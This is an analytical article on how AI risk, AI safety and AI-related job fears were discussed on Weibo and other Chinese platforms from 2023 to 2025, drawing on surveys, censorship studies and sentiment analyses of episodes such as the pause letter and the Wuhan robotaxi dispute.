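# AI risk and AI safety on Weibo and Chinese social media, 2023–2025

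## How topics trend and disappear on Weibo

Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese internet users argued about many of the same AI warnings and events as people elsewhere, including the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems, the fight for control of OpenAI that November, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's rise to international attention in January 2025. Their discussions covered jobs, rivalry with the United States, and existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

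Much of the discussion of AI risk on Chinese social media took place on Weibo, the country's largest public microblogging platform. *2023年微博热点趋势报告* (2024), a report on Weibo trends from Renmin University of China's Research Center for Journalism and Social Development, gives the company's own figure of 605 million monthly users at the end of September 2023. Longer and more technical discussions took place on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and on WeChat public accounts, the publishing channels inside China's dominant messaging app. The companies that run these platforms must enforce state content rules. English-language accounts of what "Chinese netizens" think often rely on a few translated comments and a view count, so it matters how those comments and counts are produced.

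### From hashtag to hot search list

A topic on Weibo starts as a hashtag, a phrase between two # signs. State media accounts start some of the biggest ones. Manya Koetse's *The Hashtagification of Chinese Propaganda*, on What's on Weibo, describes how the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily launched the hashtag "I Love You, China", whose page has had more than eight billion views. In other campaigns, state media, companies and celebrities promote one hashtag at the same time.

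Posts then gather under the hashtag, and each time Weibo displays one of them the view count goes up. With enough activity the topic enters the hot search list, a ranking of 50 topics that Weibo updates every minute. In August 2021 the company answered complaints about the list by publishing a formula for a topic's "hotness", which Cui and Kertész (2022), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, reproduce:

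H = (S + D + R) × I

S stands for searches, D for posts and reposts, R for reads, and I for the rate at which people interact with the topic's search page. Because I multiplies the rest, a topic that many people see but nobody interacts with scores low. Angry and approving responses count equally. Appearing on the list also brings in new searches and reads, which raise the score further.

The formula only partly determines what appears on Weibo's trending list. Weibo sells labelled advertising places among the ranked topics and keeps an unranked slot above first place, often for "positive energy", the official term for uplifting content. *Weibo Denies Top 50 List Is Commercially Manipulated* (Zhang, 2021) summarises the company's own account of how it manages the list. Weibo says it gives official outlets priority in public emergencies, blocks keywords that government agencies or authoritative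 media have declared to be rumours, and allows a major negative social news story only one place on the list.

Cui and Kertész looked for further intervention by recording the list every five minutes from May to September 2020. Almost no new hashtags entered between midnight and 7 a.m., a much sharper drop than users' sleeping hours would produce. A topic on the list at midnight could therefore stay there all night with little competition. Some hashtags also stayed at particular ranks in a way that ordinary competition does not explain, and topics from international politics were over-represented at three of the four ranks where this happened. They infer from these patterns that the platform intervened, but they had no access to its internal decisions, and Weibo changed the list's layout in 2021.

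There is also an unofficial trade in places on the trending list. In *从公共镜像到算法商品*, a Chinese journal article, 吴 and 王 (2025) call for open labelling and pricing of paid topics and an end to the underground market. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, reported that Weibo barred 38 hashtags from the list for three months because it suspected someone had paid to promote them. The hashtags stayed on the platform, and a search for one of them still returned over 500 results.

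A hashtag's wording also affects whether it trends. *#"意味着什么?* (吕 and 杜, 2024), a computational study of the hashtags that trended in 2023, found that open appeals to empathy, a story-like form and a focus on a telling detail helped topics onto the trending list. 中国人民大学新闻与社会发展研究中心 lists among its ten trends for that year that international events need a Chinese angle to attract wide attention. Both findings put AI risk at a disadvantage, because an argument about loss of control makes a worse hashtag than the sacking of a chief executive, whatever users think of the argument.

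### Views, comments and summaries as evidence

Eight billion views is about thirteen for every monthly user of Weibo. Weibo counts a view each time a hashtag is displayed, so a person who scrolls past the same one on several days is counted each time, even if they dislike it. A high count shows that a topic had exposure, but it doesn't measure how many people read the posts or what they thought of them.

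Quoted comments are closer to opinion, but they reach a foreign reader only after users chose to post them, moderators left them up, and a journalist found them striking enough to translate. A few such comments can show that a view existed and could be published, but not how common it was among users, let alone among the Chinese public.

Since 2024 Weibo has offered a third kind of evidence, summaries of trending discussions written by its own AI. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* covers 2,421 hashtags from the hot search list of November 2024 that had such a summary. The study found that the AI works from a sample of posts, so it compared three sets of text: 644,485 posts under the hashtags, the 22,172 posts that the AI had sampled, and the summaries. A language model trained to detect sentiment scored each text on a scale that usually runs from −2 (negative)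 to 2 (positive).

| Text | Mean sentiment |
|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 |
| Posts the system sampled | 0.45 |
| AI-written summaries | 1.04 |

The summaries misstate users' sentiment, and nearly all of the distortion arises when the system writes them, because the sampling step adds only 0.06. Some of the gap may come from style, since a sentiment model could score smooth official prose as more cheerful than slang. The "all posts" figure also covers only posts still online when the researchers collected them.

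They then tested whether the rosy summaries changed what people wrote next. They compared how sentiment changed after a topic last appeared on the list, under hashtags with and without a summary, and found no significant difference for either positive or negative summaries. At that time, users had to scroll to a folded box in the mobile app and open it, so few may have read the summaries. The summaries pose a greater risk to outsiders, who may rely on them to gauge public opinion.

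### The layers of control

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), which regulates online content, makes platforms primarily responsible for what appears on them under its 2018 rules for microblogs, *微博客信息服务管理规定*. Companies must review posts, manage comments, prepare for emergencies, run a chief-editor system and guide public opinion in the "correct" direction. The CAC can punish a company that displeases it. In June 2020 it suspended Weibo's hot search list for a week because Weibo had removed posts about an alleged affair of a senior executive at Alibaba, one of Weibo's shareholders.

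Officials also request the removal of specific material. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) gives an example from September 2025, when microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. The authorities asked media to withdraw the footage, and discussion of "150 years old" rose briefly on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes that automated filters routinely scan text, images and video, and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases.

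Users can also face penalties on their accounts. In the case of the 38 hashtags, Weibo barred the accounts that had spread them from creating new hashtags for three months. Its community rules, in a translation hosted by DigiChina, forbid users to break the law on the platform and commit the company to work with judicial bodies.

Users who know how Weibo filters and removes posts censor themselves, either by avoiding a subject or by writing about it in puns and homophones that filters miss. Self-censorship leaves no deleted posts for researchers to count. It is one possible explanation for the omissions in Chinese retellings of *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to build superhuman AI.

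### What censors remove and what they leave

The best-known evidence on the censors' aims is King, Pan and Roberts's *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). In the first half of 2011, they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They covered 85 topics, from the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts.

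Discussion of most topics came in bursts, and the researchers matched each of 87 bursts to an event. Two coders independently sorted the events into five kinds and agreed on 86 of them. For each burst, the researchers calculated how much larger the share of posts removed by censors was during the burst than at other times. Events with potential for collective action involved protests, crowds, people who had organised them before, or nationalist anger of the kind that had led to them. The average difference for these events was 27 percentage points, compared with −1 for government policy and −4 for other news.

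The researchers also found that criticising the state did not make a post more likely to disappear. In three cases of collective action (the arrest of Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou), censors removed about 80% of posts, whether they attacked the state or supported it. On the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, they removed about 10%, again regardless of the side taken. One heavily censored burst of posts had no political content. It concerned a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops. Censors removed pornography and criticism of themselves at high rates throughout the six months, not only during bursts. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports two studies by King's team that point to collective action as the target.

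The finding implies fairly clearly that censors will leave up most posts about AI exterminating humanity in some future decade, because such posts don't gather crowds in any Chinese city. It also implies that they will delete posts about workers organising against machines, even those that side with the company. The 2024 robotaxi dispute comes close to being this kind of organising.

The prediction is uncertain because the data are from 2011 and King and colleagues left out short posts like those on Weibo. Their method could not detect keyword blocking or self-censorship, and it did not measure demotion on a trending list, which can hide a subject without deleting posts. A case from June 2023 also fits the theory poorly. China Digital Times' *Weibo Censors Sohu News Infographics for Being Too Informative* (2023) reports that nine graphics about social problems disappeared from Weibo within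 days, including one stating that youth unemployment had passed 20%. Most of the figures came from government bodies and major media, and the originals stayed online. Nobody had called for a protest. A single case cannot overturn a study of thousands of posts, but it suggests that by 2023 bad economic news could be enough to prompt censorship. Complaints about AI and unemployment may therefore be more likely to be censored than the 2011 pattern implies, even without protests.

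### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) explains how this blurs discussion of AI. A text on AI *anquan* may deal with catastrophic loss of control, the cybersecurity of a model, or keeping politically sensitive material out of its answers. The CAC's early AI rules required *anquan* evaluations of algorithms to control the spread of unwanted content.

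Context sometimes makes the meaning of *anquan* clear. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, and Sheehan reads this as a reference to large-scale threats to the public because the clause appears alongside food, drug and biological safety. A hashtag of six or eight characters seldom provides that much context, so the number of posts about "AI *anquan*" cannot show how many people are worried about extinction.

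### The discussion before ChatGPT

Chinese users had been debating the dangers of AI for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) searched WeChat public accounts and Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020. After removing duplicates, plain news reports and very short answers, they coded 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts by hand.

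Researchers in AI ethics and governance wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles, while members of the general public wrote 65.3% of the Zhihu posts. The concerns raised on each site differed accordingly. On WeChat, the most common were responsibility when systems fail (18.1% of concerns), privacy (16.5%) and bias (16.1%). Most examples of bias came from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software; the only Chinese examples were about commercial platforms that charged customers different prices. Zhihu users rarely mentioned privacy (2.9%) and more often mentioned jobs (11.7%), inequality (9.4%) and human autonomy (9.4%).

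"Concerns for humanity" made up 10.3% on WeChat. The paper gives 9.1% for Zhihu, but this is probably a mistake, because it also ranks jobs second at 11.7% and describes the future of humanity as a leading worry on the site. The other seven shares for Zhihu add up to only 44.5%, so the true figure may be several times higher. This broad category covers both science-fiction fears of machines overtaking people, which were especially common on Zhihu before 2018, and the fear that care and teaching will lose their human touch.

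On Zhihu, 38.7% of posts stressed the risks of AI and 19.4% its benefits, compared with 27.1% and 7.1% of WeChat articles. Most of the rest weighed both or gave no verdict. The sample includes only people who chose to write about ethics and whose posts turned up in two search engines, so it is weak evidence of how common such worries were among other users. But it shows that people in China could publish fears about AI well before the Western warnings of 2023. Zhihu users drew on *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, while WeChat authors often cited *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that outthink people. WeChat authors most often asked the state for laws and standards, whereas the most common advice on Zhihu was that people should improve themselves and adapt, for instance by learning some programming.

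## 2023: from the pause letter to the OpenAI board crisis

### Weibo after ChatGPT

When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Weibo users had already been posting about ChatGPT for four months. For *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 145,219 of their posts, dating from the chatbot's release on 30 November 2022 to 4 May 2023. They searched for the hashtag #ChatGPT with keywords such as "artificial intelligence", "homework", "cheating" and "law". They used a language model to label each post positive, negative or neutral, then compared posts from before and after mid-March, when OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4.

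Most posts were neutral, a label that included those only passing on news. Before GPT-4, 18.4% of posts about AI in general were negative and 7.6% were positive. Among posts about education, 15% were negative and 2.3% were positive, while 41.9% of those about exams and cheating were negative. After GPT-4 was released, the negative share of posts about exams and cheating fell to 23.7%, and the positive share of posts about homework rose from 4.7% to 17.9%. Attitudes in posts about law and ethics hardly changed, with about 1% positive in both periods.

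Tian and colleagues conclude that users warmed to AI as it improved. But only 5,780 of the 24,647 people who posted after GPT-4's release had also posted before it. The rest were newcomers, who may have liked ChatGPT from the start, so the averages could have shifted without anybody changing their mind.

The study is weak evidence about existential risk, because none of the keywords concerned extinction or loss of control. A search for "moral ethics" returned 333 posts, compared with 53,048 for "AI". The total of 145,219 is the sum of the results for each keyword, so a post that matched two keywords may be counted twice. The word "safe" became more common after GPT-4's release, which Tian and colleagues take as a possible sign of worry about AI's effect on human intelligence. But the Chinese word is probably *anquan*, which could just as well refer to data leaks. The period after GPT-4's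 release also includes the pause letter, so GPT-4 may not have prompted the change.

Many of the people posting had no easy way to use ChatGPT. What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China*, written in February 2023, reports that the Chinese authorities had not blocked it but that OpenAI did not accept registrations from mainland China or Hong Kong. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered ready-made accounts until about 9 February, when users noticed that Taobao had blocked the search term and that similar services had disappeared from WeChat. Tian and colleagues think the limits on access did little to hold back discussion, noting that ChatGPT drew about 16 times as many posts a month as Ernie Bot, the rival from the Chinese company Baidu. That comparison shows ChatGPT was the more popular subject, but not how much people would have written if they had been free to use it.

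There is less evidence of limits on posts about ChatGPT. The Taobao block had its own Weibo hashtag, and commenters wrote that a Chinese ChatGPT was impossible because too many words were sensitive. These remarks stayed up long enough for a journalist to translate them, even though censors had removed criticism of censorship at high rates in 2011. They cannot be used to estimate how many similar posts disappeared.

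According to What's on Weibo, a hashtag from these weeks about the state broadcaster CCTV's list of ten professions that ChatGPT could replace had over 120 million views, and one about the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that ChatGPT is basically "high-tech plagiarism" had 56 million. Users also kept asking why a Chinese company had not built ChatGPT first. Jiang Ruxiang, a sociology professor at Peking University, answered in a video that Chinese technology companies prefer quickly profitable applications to years of research. Some commenters thought China could still catch up, a concern that also shaped one of the most prominent Chinese replies to the pause letter.

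### The pause letter

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk was its best-known signatory. Some Chinese media covered the news with alarming headlines. The title of Redian News' WeChat article, which survives on a mirror site, begins *别让GPT-4再进化!* ("Don't let GPT-4 evolve any further!"). It is unknown how many Weibo users saw the letter, because accounts of its reception in China do not record a hashtag or a view count.

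The most detailed evidence of Chinese reactions to the letter is a survey led by Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who specialises in AI ethics. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports the answers of 566 people who filled in an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April, six days after the letter came out. The numbers of people in the table were calculated from the percentages.

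| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would have no effect | 29.51% | 167 |

These answers account for 527 people, and the published results do not show what the other 39 chose. The last two rows add up to 60%, but not everyone in them necessarily opposed a pause. A person who expects nothing from a six-month pause may think that AI is harmless or that the danger is far too great for six months to matter.

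Supporters worried that nobody can see inside large models or explain what they do, that people will misuse them, and that regulation is too slow. Some feared unemployment, and others feared that a model might become conscious or that AI might enslave or destroy humanity. Zeng's team did not publish how many people gave each reason, so the survey does not show how many feared extinction.

The team grouped opponents' reasons with those of people who expected no effect. Some in this combined group thought the benefits of large models outweighed the harms, or that China could govern the technology while continuing to develop it. Others considered a real halt impossible and called the letter "just a show". A few thought large models were overrated and did not lead to real intelligence, so fears about them were pointless.

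Respondents agreed much more about rules than about the pause. 90.81% said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, as did 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence calls this a consensus, but it was a fairly easy one to reach, because the question mentioned no drawbacks and did not specify what the framework would require. The Chinese questionnaire may also have used *anquan* for "safety", a word that can also mean "security".

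The survey is also a poor guide to the views of Weibo users or the wider Chinese public. Respondents were largely specialists, in fields from large AI models to psychology and medicine. Before taking part, 92.05% already knew about large models and 85.16% had tried a product based on one, even though OpenAI did not accept users from China then. People with strong views on AI were probably also more willing to respond. Among those who worked on large models, 45.71% opposed the pause and 81.43% wanted the mandatory framework. Those percentages would fit a group of only 70 people, so small differences between professions mean little.

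Some Chinese experts signed the letter, and the three who spoke to the South China Morning Post for *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* had quite different reasons. Only one, named Cai, described anything close to existential risk. Cai thought that people had only "a couple of years" before AI outgrew them, and that they could not simply pray for a smarter machine to have compassion. Another, Zhang, wanted companies to coordinate their work on large models and expected many people to lose their jobs, but did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, was concerned about homework and exams. The university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while it worked out a policy.

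Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, rejected the letter in a Weibo post on 30 March. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry* (Liu, 2023), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, summarises the post. Zhou argued that the biggest risk to security would be not developing such models, because they will bring a new industrial revolution and make countries more competitive. He estimated that Chinese companies were still two years behind GPT-4 and concluded that it was too early for them to worry about the dangers. His argument depends on a particular sense of *anquan* (security), since he feared that China would fall behind, whereas the letter's signatories feared that AI would escape human control. As the head of a technology company, he also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

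Other companies apparently agreed with Zhou. A photo caption in China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) reports that "leading Chinese tech companies" did not want a pause and promised to develop AI responsibly instead. The caption doesn't name the companies and dates their statements to the same Thursday as Zhou's post, so it may partly refer to him.

The opinion article under that photo took the opposite side. It called for a "suspension button" for giant AI systems as the only way to keep them from becoming uncontrollable, and it warned of risks to human survival. China Daily writes in English, largely for foreigners, so the article doesn't show what Weibo users were reading. But a state newspaper could endorse the pause while Chinese companies were rejecting it, so the authorities had probably not adopted a position against the letter by early April.

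### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, announced that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes his explanation on Twitter that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI" without having to consider the effect on the company. Hinton later became well known in China, particularly after he visited Shanghai in 2025, but reports about Weibo barely mention this first warning. What's on Weibo's newsletter for that week, *Weibo Watch* (2023), lists the May Day holiday, the coronation of Charles III, a craze for barbecue in the city of Zibo and a singing kindergarten teacher among its trends, but no AI story.

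The news probably drew less attention because it broke during one of China's busiest holidays, when people made 274 million trips. The newsletter also covers only an editor's selection of the week's trends, so it could have left out a hashtag about Hinton that was on the hot search list for a few hours.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The South China Morning Post reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Several Chinese experts also signed. There is no documented Weibo hashtag, view count or set of translated comments for this event either.

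Chinese readers could learn about the statement from Fortune's Chinese site, which published a translation of an article by Bove (2023) on 3 June. A photo caption mentioned Altman's warning of a possible risk of extinction. The article called Hinton and his fellow signatory Yoshua Bengio "godfathers" of AI and mentioned the pause letter. It also included the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation. The English original, printed below the translation, quotes Hinton telling CNN that he had not signed the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't."

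Although they were on opposite sides of the rivalry, Hinton and Zhou thus reached the same conclusion. Hinton expected a pause to fail because China would keep developing AI, and Zhou wanted China to do so because it was behind.

The hashtags are more likely to be missing because the statement attracted little attention outside technology circles, or because it trended briefly and nobody who writes about Weibo in English recorded it, than because of censorship. A mainland business site could discuss human extinction openly, which makes censorship an unconvincing explanation. It is unclear from the surviving evidence which of the other two is correct.

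### The OpenAI board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Microsoft offered Altman a job, and more than 730 OpenAI employees threatened to resign unless the board brought him back and stepped down. By the following Wednesday the company had announced that he would return.

The main English record of Chinese reactions is a Global Times article from that Wednesday, *Chinese netizens let their imaginations run wild as Sam Altman returns* (2023). Global Times is a state newspaper, and its journalists chose and translated the comments for foreign readers. They claim the power struggle had "swept across Chinese social media" but give no hashtag or view count.

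The board crisis was not one of the biggest topics of the year on Weibo. The report on 2023 Weibo trends by 中国人民大学新闻与社会发展研究中心 counts only topics that gathered more than a billion views within 72 hours, and it lists neither the crisis nor any of the year's AI warnings. Foreign business and technical news could reach that level. The report's eight international events include the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and its list of stories that led users to share scientific explanations includes the excitement over a supposed room-temperature superconductor. However, the report leaves out special-interest fields such as games, sport and cars, and it may have left out AI news for the same reason. The crisis could still have been a major subject among people who follow technology.

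Most of the comments in Global Times treat the affair as entertainment. Users joked that "Even Netflix couldn't write this" and imagined the director David Fincher making another film with Jesse Eisenberg, a reference to *The Social Network*, their drama about the founding of Facebook. A Weibo user guessed that the company had given in to the threat of resignations, but neither this remark nor the jokes concerned the dangers of AI.

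One post linked Altman's dismissal to AI risk through a science-fiction story. In it, somebody travels through time to arrange the dismissal, stop a crucial version of ChatGPT and "buy humanity precious time to retaliate". Global Times takes the post as a reflection of people's concern that the abuse of AI may one day threaten humanity. That reads a lot into a joke, since humanity in the story seems to be fighting the AI itself, not people who abuse it, and a person can enjoy such a plot without believing in it. The post does show that at least one user connected the boardroom fight with human survival and expected readers to understand the connection.

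Other users made the point seriously. They saw Altman's return as a victory for commerce, and thought that if AI ever threatened humanity, people would look back on this week as an important moment, when a few humans had tried to slow AI down but were "powerless in the face of capitalists". This is the clearest statement of existential worry in the Chinese comments on any of the four events. It also suits a state newspaper, because it blames American capitalism, and Global Times did not report how many people shared it. Without a second, independent selection of comments, we cannot tell whether the newspaper chose this opinion because it was common or because it was convenient.

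Chinese readers saw news coverage that took different views of the crisis. Confino (2023), in *CEO被罢免,员工暴动,微软介入,OpenAI到底发生了什么?*, an explainer on Fortune's Chinese site, places the crisis within a wider debate about how to develop a potentially transformative technology safely. He describes a year of disagreement between Altman, who was speeding up the sale of OpenAI's products, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. He adds that critics feared Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things could have terrible consequences when the technology threatens human survival. A report in China Daily was closer to the investors' view. It described people wondering how the board could have been "naive enough" to think it would outmanoeuvre Altman, and anger in Silicon Valley that four board members had stood in the way of faster progress.

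Global Times also asked two Chinese academics to explain the affair. Li Zonghui, who works on AI law at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, thought the two camps at OpenAI were closer than they seemed, because even a laboratory that puts safety first needs a lot of money for research and so can't ignore profit. Li added that investors lead AI research in China, and that a non-profit could not do it.

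Zhu Rongsheng, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, explained why China had not had its own controversy about whether to prevent risks or speed up development. Zhu said the government had reacted quickly with several regulations, while companies were busy exploring what AI could do. Zhu also thought that power over AI was concentrated in a few American companies, whereas China had many closely matched competitors.

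China had a similar controversy, contrary to what Zhu's explanation assumes, although no Chinese company had fallen apart over it. Seven months earlier, the specialists in Zeng's survey had split almost evenly over the pause, and a state newspaper had called for one within days of Zhou's post against it. Early regulation may have helped keep the disagreement quiet, but it did not remove the cause. Nearly all of Zeng's respondents wanted binding rules for large models, yet they still disagreed about whether to stop building more powerful ones.

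## 2024: robotaxis and the fear of losing work

### Concern about jobs before the Wuhan dispute

Chinese internet users were worrying about AI and jobs well before robotaxis became a national topic. In 2023, the pause letter and CCTV's list of professions at risk from ChatGPT both prompted such fears. But those fears were about what a chatbot might one day do to whole professions, and users had no particular company or group of workers to argue about.

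In early 2024, jobs were still not a leading concern among people who knew a lot about AI. That April, researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Of these students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. A year after the pause letter, 35% supported a pause on large AI systems and 43% opposed it. About 17% thought AI could threaten human existence, while 64% did not.

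The students also ranked the risks that concerned them most. Surveillance came first, followed by misinformation, existential risk, political tension, wealth inequality, bias and the welfare of AI systems themselves. Unemployment does not appear in this ranking, so the survey does not measure how much the students feared it. They were also among the country's young people with the best career prospects, and they volunteered through online forums for a small payment.

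In early 2024, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, asked about jobs in an exercise with about 12 people who inform Chinese government regulation and company policy on AI. They ranked AI's effect on employment sixth out of seven risks. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan explains that officials had learned from four decades of rapid growth to expect new jobs to replace old ones. People in China had lived through enormous disruption since the 1980s, and most had become much richer.

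### The robotaxi dispute in Wuhan

Baidu had been allowed to run taxis without a safety driver in Wuhan, a city of about 14 million people, since 2022. Its service is called Apollo Go in English and Luobo Kuaipao, or "Radish Run", in Chinese. Residents nicknamed the slow, cautious cars "silly radishes", but the rides were cheap. According to Sixth Tone's *Baidu’s Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*, a 10-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car.

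Human drivers were already short of work. China had more than 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in May 2024, about twice as many as in July 2021, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC New York. Many had turned to driving after losing other work. In May 2024, the Wuhan authorities warned that the city's ride-hailing market was becoming oversaturated.

In late June, a letter began circulating online in which a Wuhan taxi company asked for lower taxes and for tighter limits on robotaxis and ride-hailing cars. The company claimed that falling income had forced it to take four of its 159 taxis off the road since April. CNBC could not verify the document. Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) names the signatory as Wuhan Jianshe Automotive Passenger Transportation and quotes its complaint that technology "makes the lower class hungry". Sheehan points out that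 most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, which had been taking taxi drivers' customers for years. The shorter passages about robotaxis started an argument online.

On Sunday 7 July an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan's Hanyang District. Videos of a person on the road in front of the car were trending within hours. Baidu called the collision mild, and Apollo Go said on 10 July that the pedestrian had crossed against a red light and had no significant injuries. ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* cites the newspaper Shanghai Daily, which observed that comments largely supported Baidu because the pedestrian had broken the law.

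The argument about jobs grew over the next few days. On 10 July, Apollo Go reached Weibo's top ten after reports of soaring orders in Wuhan. In popular posts, users predicted that driverless cars would soon spread across the country, and some used a hashtag to ask whether the cars were "stealing people's rice bowls", a Chinese metaphor for livelihoods. Wu and Wang (2024) report in *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* that discussion of job losses rose to the top of social media searches that month. These reports give ranks but no view counts, so the size of the audience is unknown.

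Some of the numbers behind the alarm were wrong or out of date. Media reports had said that each robotaxi took more than 20 orders a day at its peak, and users claimed that 1,000 were already on Wuhan's roads. ECNS's *Apollo Go Robotaxi sparks debate amid employment concerns* (2024) reports two corrections by Chinese journalists. The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, traced the order figure to a report from March 2023, and a city transport official told China News Weekly that there were just over 400 cars. Baidu's target for the end of the year was 1,000.

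The order figure kept spreading despite the corrections. Three days after the story trended, *Wuhan leads China's embrace of robotaxis* (Zhao, 2024), an article for the state broadcaster CGTN, repeated it and attributed it to an account linked to the local government. Local authorities also compared the robotaxis' peak of 20 orders a day with the average of 13.2 for a human ride-hailing driver in Wuhan. Even if all 400 cars had completed 20 orders every day, they would have provided 8,000 rides, about as many as 600 human drivers. Wuhan had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers, as well as its ride-hailing drivers. Robotaxis could take some of their income in 2024, but the mass unemployment that users feared was still a prediction.

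Officials and Baidu said little about that prediction. The city's transport bureau described the taxi industry as "relatively stable" and treated the larger fleet figure as a rumour. Wuhan officials did not answer Bloomberg's questions about jobs, and Baidu declined to comment. On 12 August, Apollo Go said that its cars complemented existing transport and did not replace it, and that the business would create jobs in monitoring and testing.

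Drivers disagreed about how worried to be. Liu Yi, who had started driving part-time when construction work slowed, told Wu and Wang that "everyone will go hungry". In Sixth Tone's *In Wuhan, Robotaxis Put China’s Self-Driving Ambitions to the Test*, a veteran driver, also named Wu, expected driverless cars to spread and thought complaining about it was useless.

### Positive posts and a trending grievance

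The largest study of the discussion found more support for the robotaxis than opposition. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Surge in Public Interest in Transportation*, collected 36,096 Weibo posts and comments tagged with Apollo Go's name from January to mid-July 2024. They removed posts by official media and posts that were not about the service. Nine people labelled a sample by hand, and the researchers used 2,697 of these posts to train and test a language model, which then classified the rest.

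Although the data end on July 14, 89.56% of the posts date from that month. The model classified 21,368 posts. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Period | Posts classified | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 1,771 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| July, to the 14th | 19,597 | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| 8 July, the day after the collision | 970 | 72% | 8% | 19% |
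| 12 July, the busiest day | 6,226 | 39% | 24% | 37% |

Sentiment was very positive on the day after the collision, which fits the reports that users sided with Baidu. It worsened as the argument about jobs spread. By 12 July, positive posts were only slightly more common than negative ones. Fewer than half of the posts in July were positive, although the study's summary describes sentiment from January to July as "mostly positive".

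These numbers are rough, because the model classified only 59% of test posts correctly. A model that called every post positive would have been right about 40% of the time. Positive posts' narrow lead on 12 July therefore means very little. The overall decline is more believable if the model made similar mistakes throughout. Even then, the decline may come from new people joining the discussion, as with the ChatGPT posts of 2023. Before July, the few people posting about Apollo Go probably included many passengers and technology enthusiasts.

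Wang and colleagues found that positive posts about robotaxis dealt mostly with the technology and with users' own rides. Some users were glad to be rid of drivers who smoked or chatted. Negative posts focused on unemployment, safety and breakdowns.

A second study, *The effect of technological innovation on taxi-driver profession* by Sun, Jing and colleagues, gathered 22,835 comments from Weibo, TikTok and the lifestyle app Little Red Book. The 6,228 comments (27%) that directly concerned taxi drivers were predominantly negative about their job security. Average sentiment across all the comments therefore hides a smaller, much more negative discussion about work.

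The same person could also welcome robotaxis and worry about drivers' jobs. Eric Hu, an insurance worker from Shanghai, told Bloomberg that his robotaxi ride in Wuhan had been "good" and that cheap fares would make him a regular customer, but he worried about what would happen if all taxi drivers lost their jobs. Cheap rides gave many passengers a small benefit, while robotaxis threatened drivers' entire income. In a count of posts, a driver's post counts the same as a passenger's, even though the driver has more to lose. Users who defended Apollo Go under the "rice bowls" hashtag also helped the hashtag trend on Weibo.

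### The rumoured strike and missing posts

Sheehan heard that taxi drivers had held a kind of strike against the robotaxis, repeatedly ordering them and cancelling at the last minute until the service was effectively paralysed. The published accounts do not mention this, and Sheehan found no trace of it online. It may have been a rumour or a misunderstanding, or censors may have removed every mention, though Sheehan thinks such thorough censorship would be unusual.

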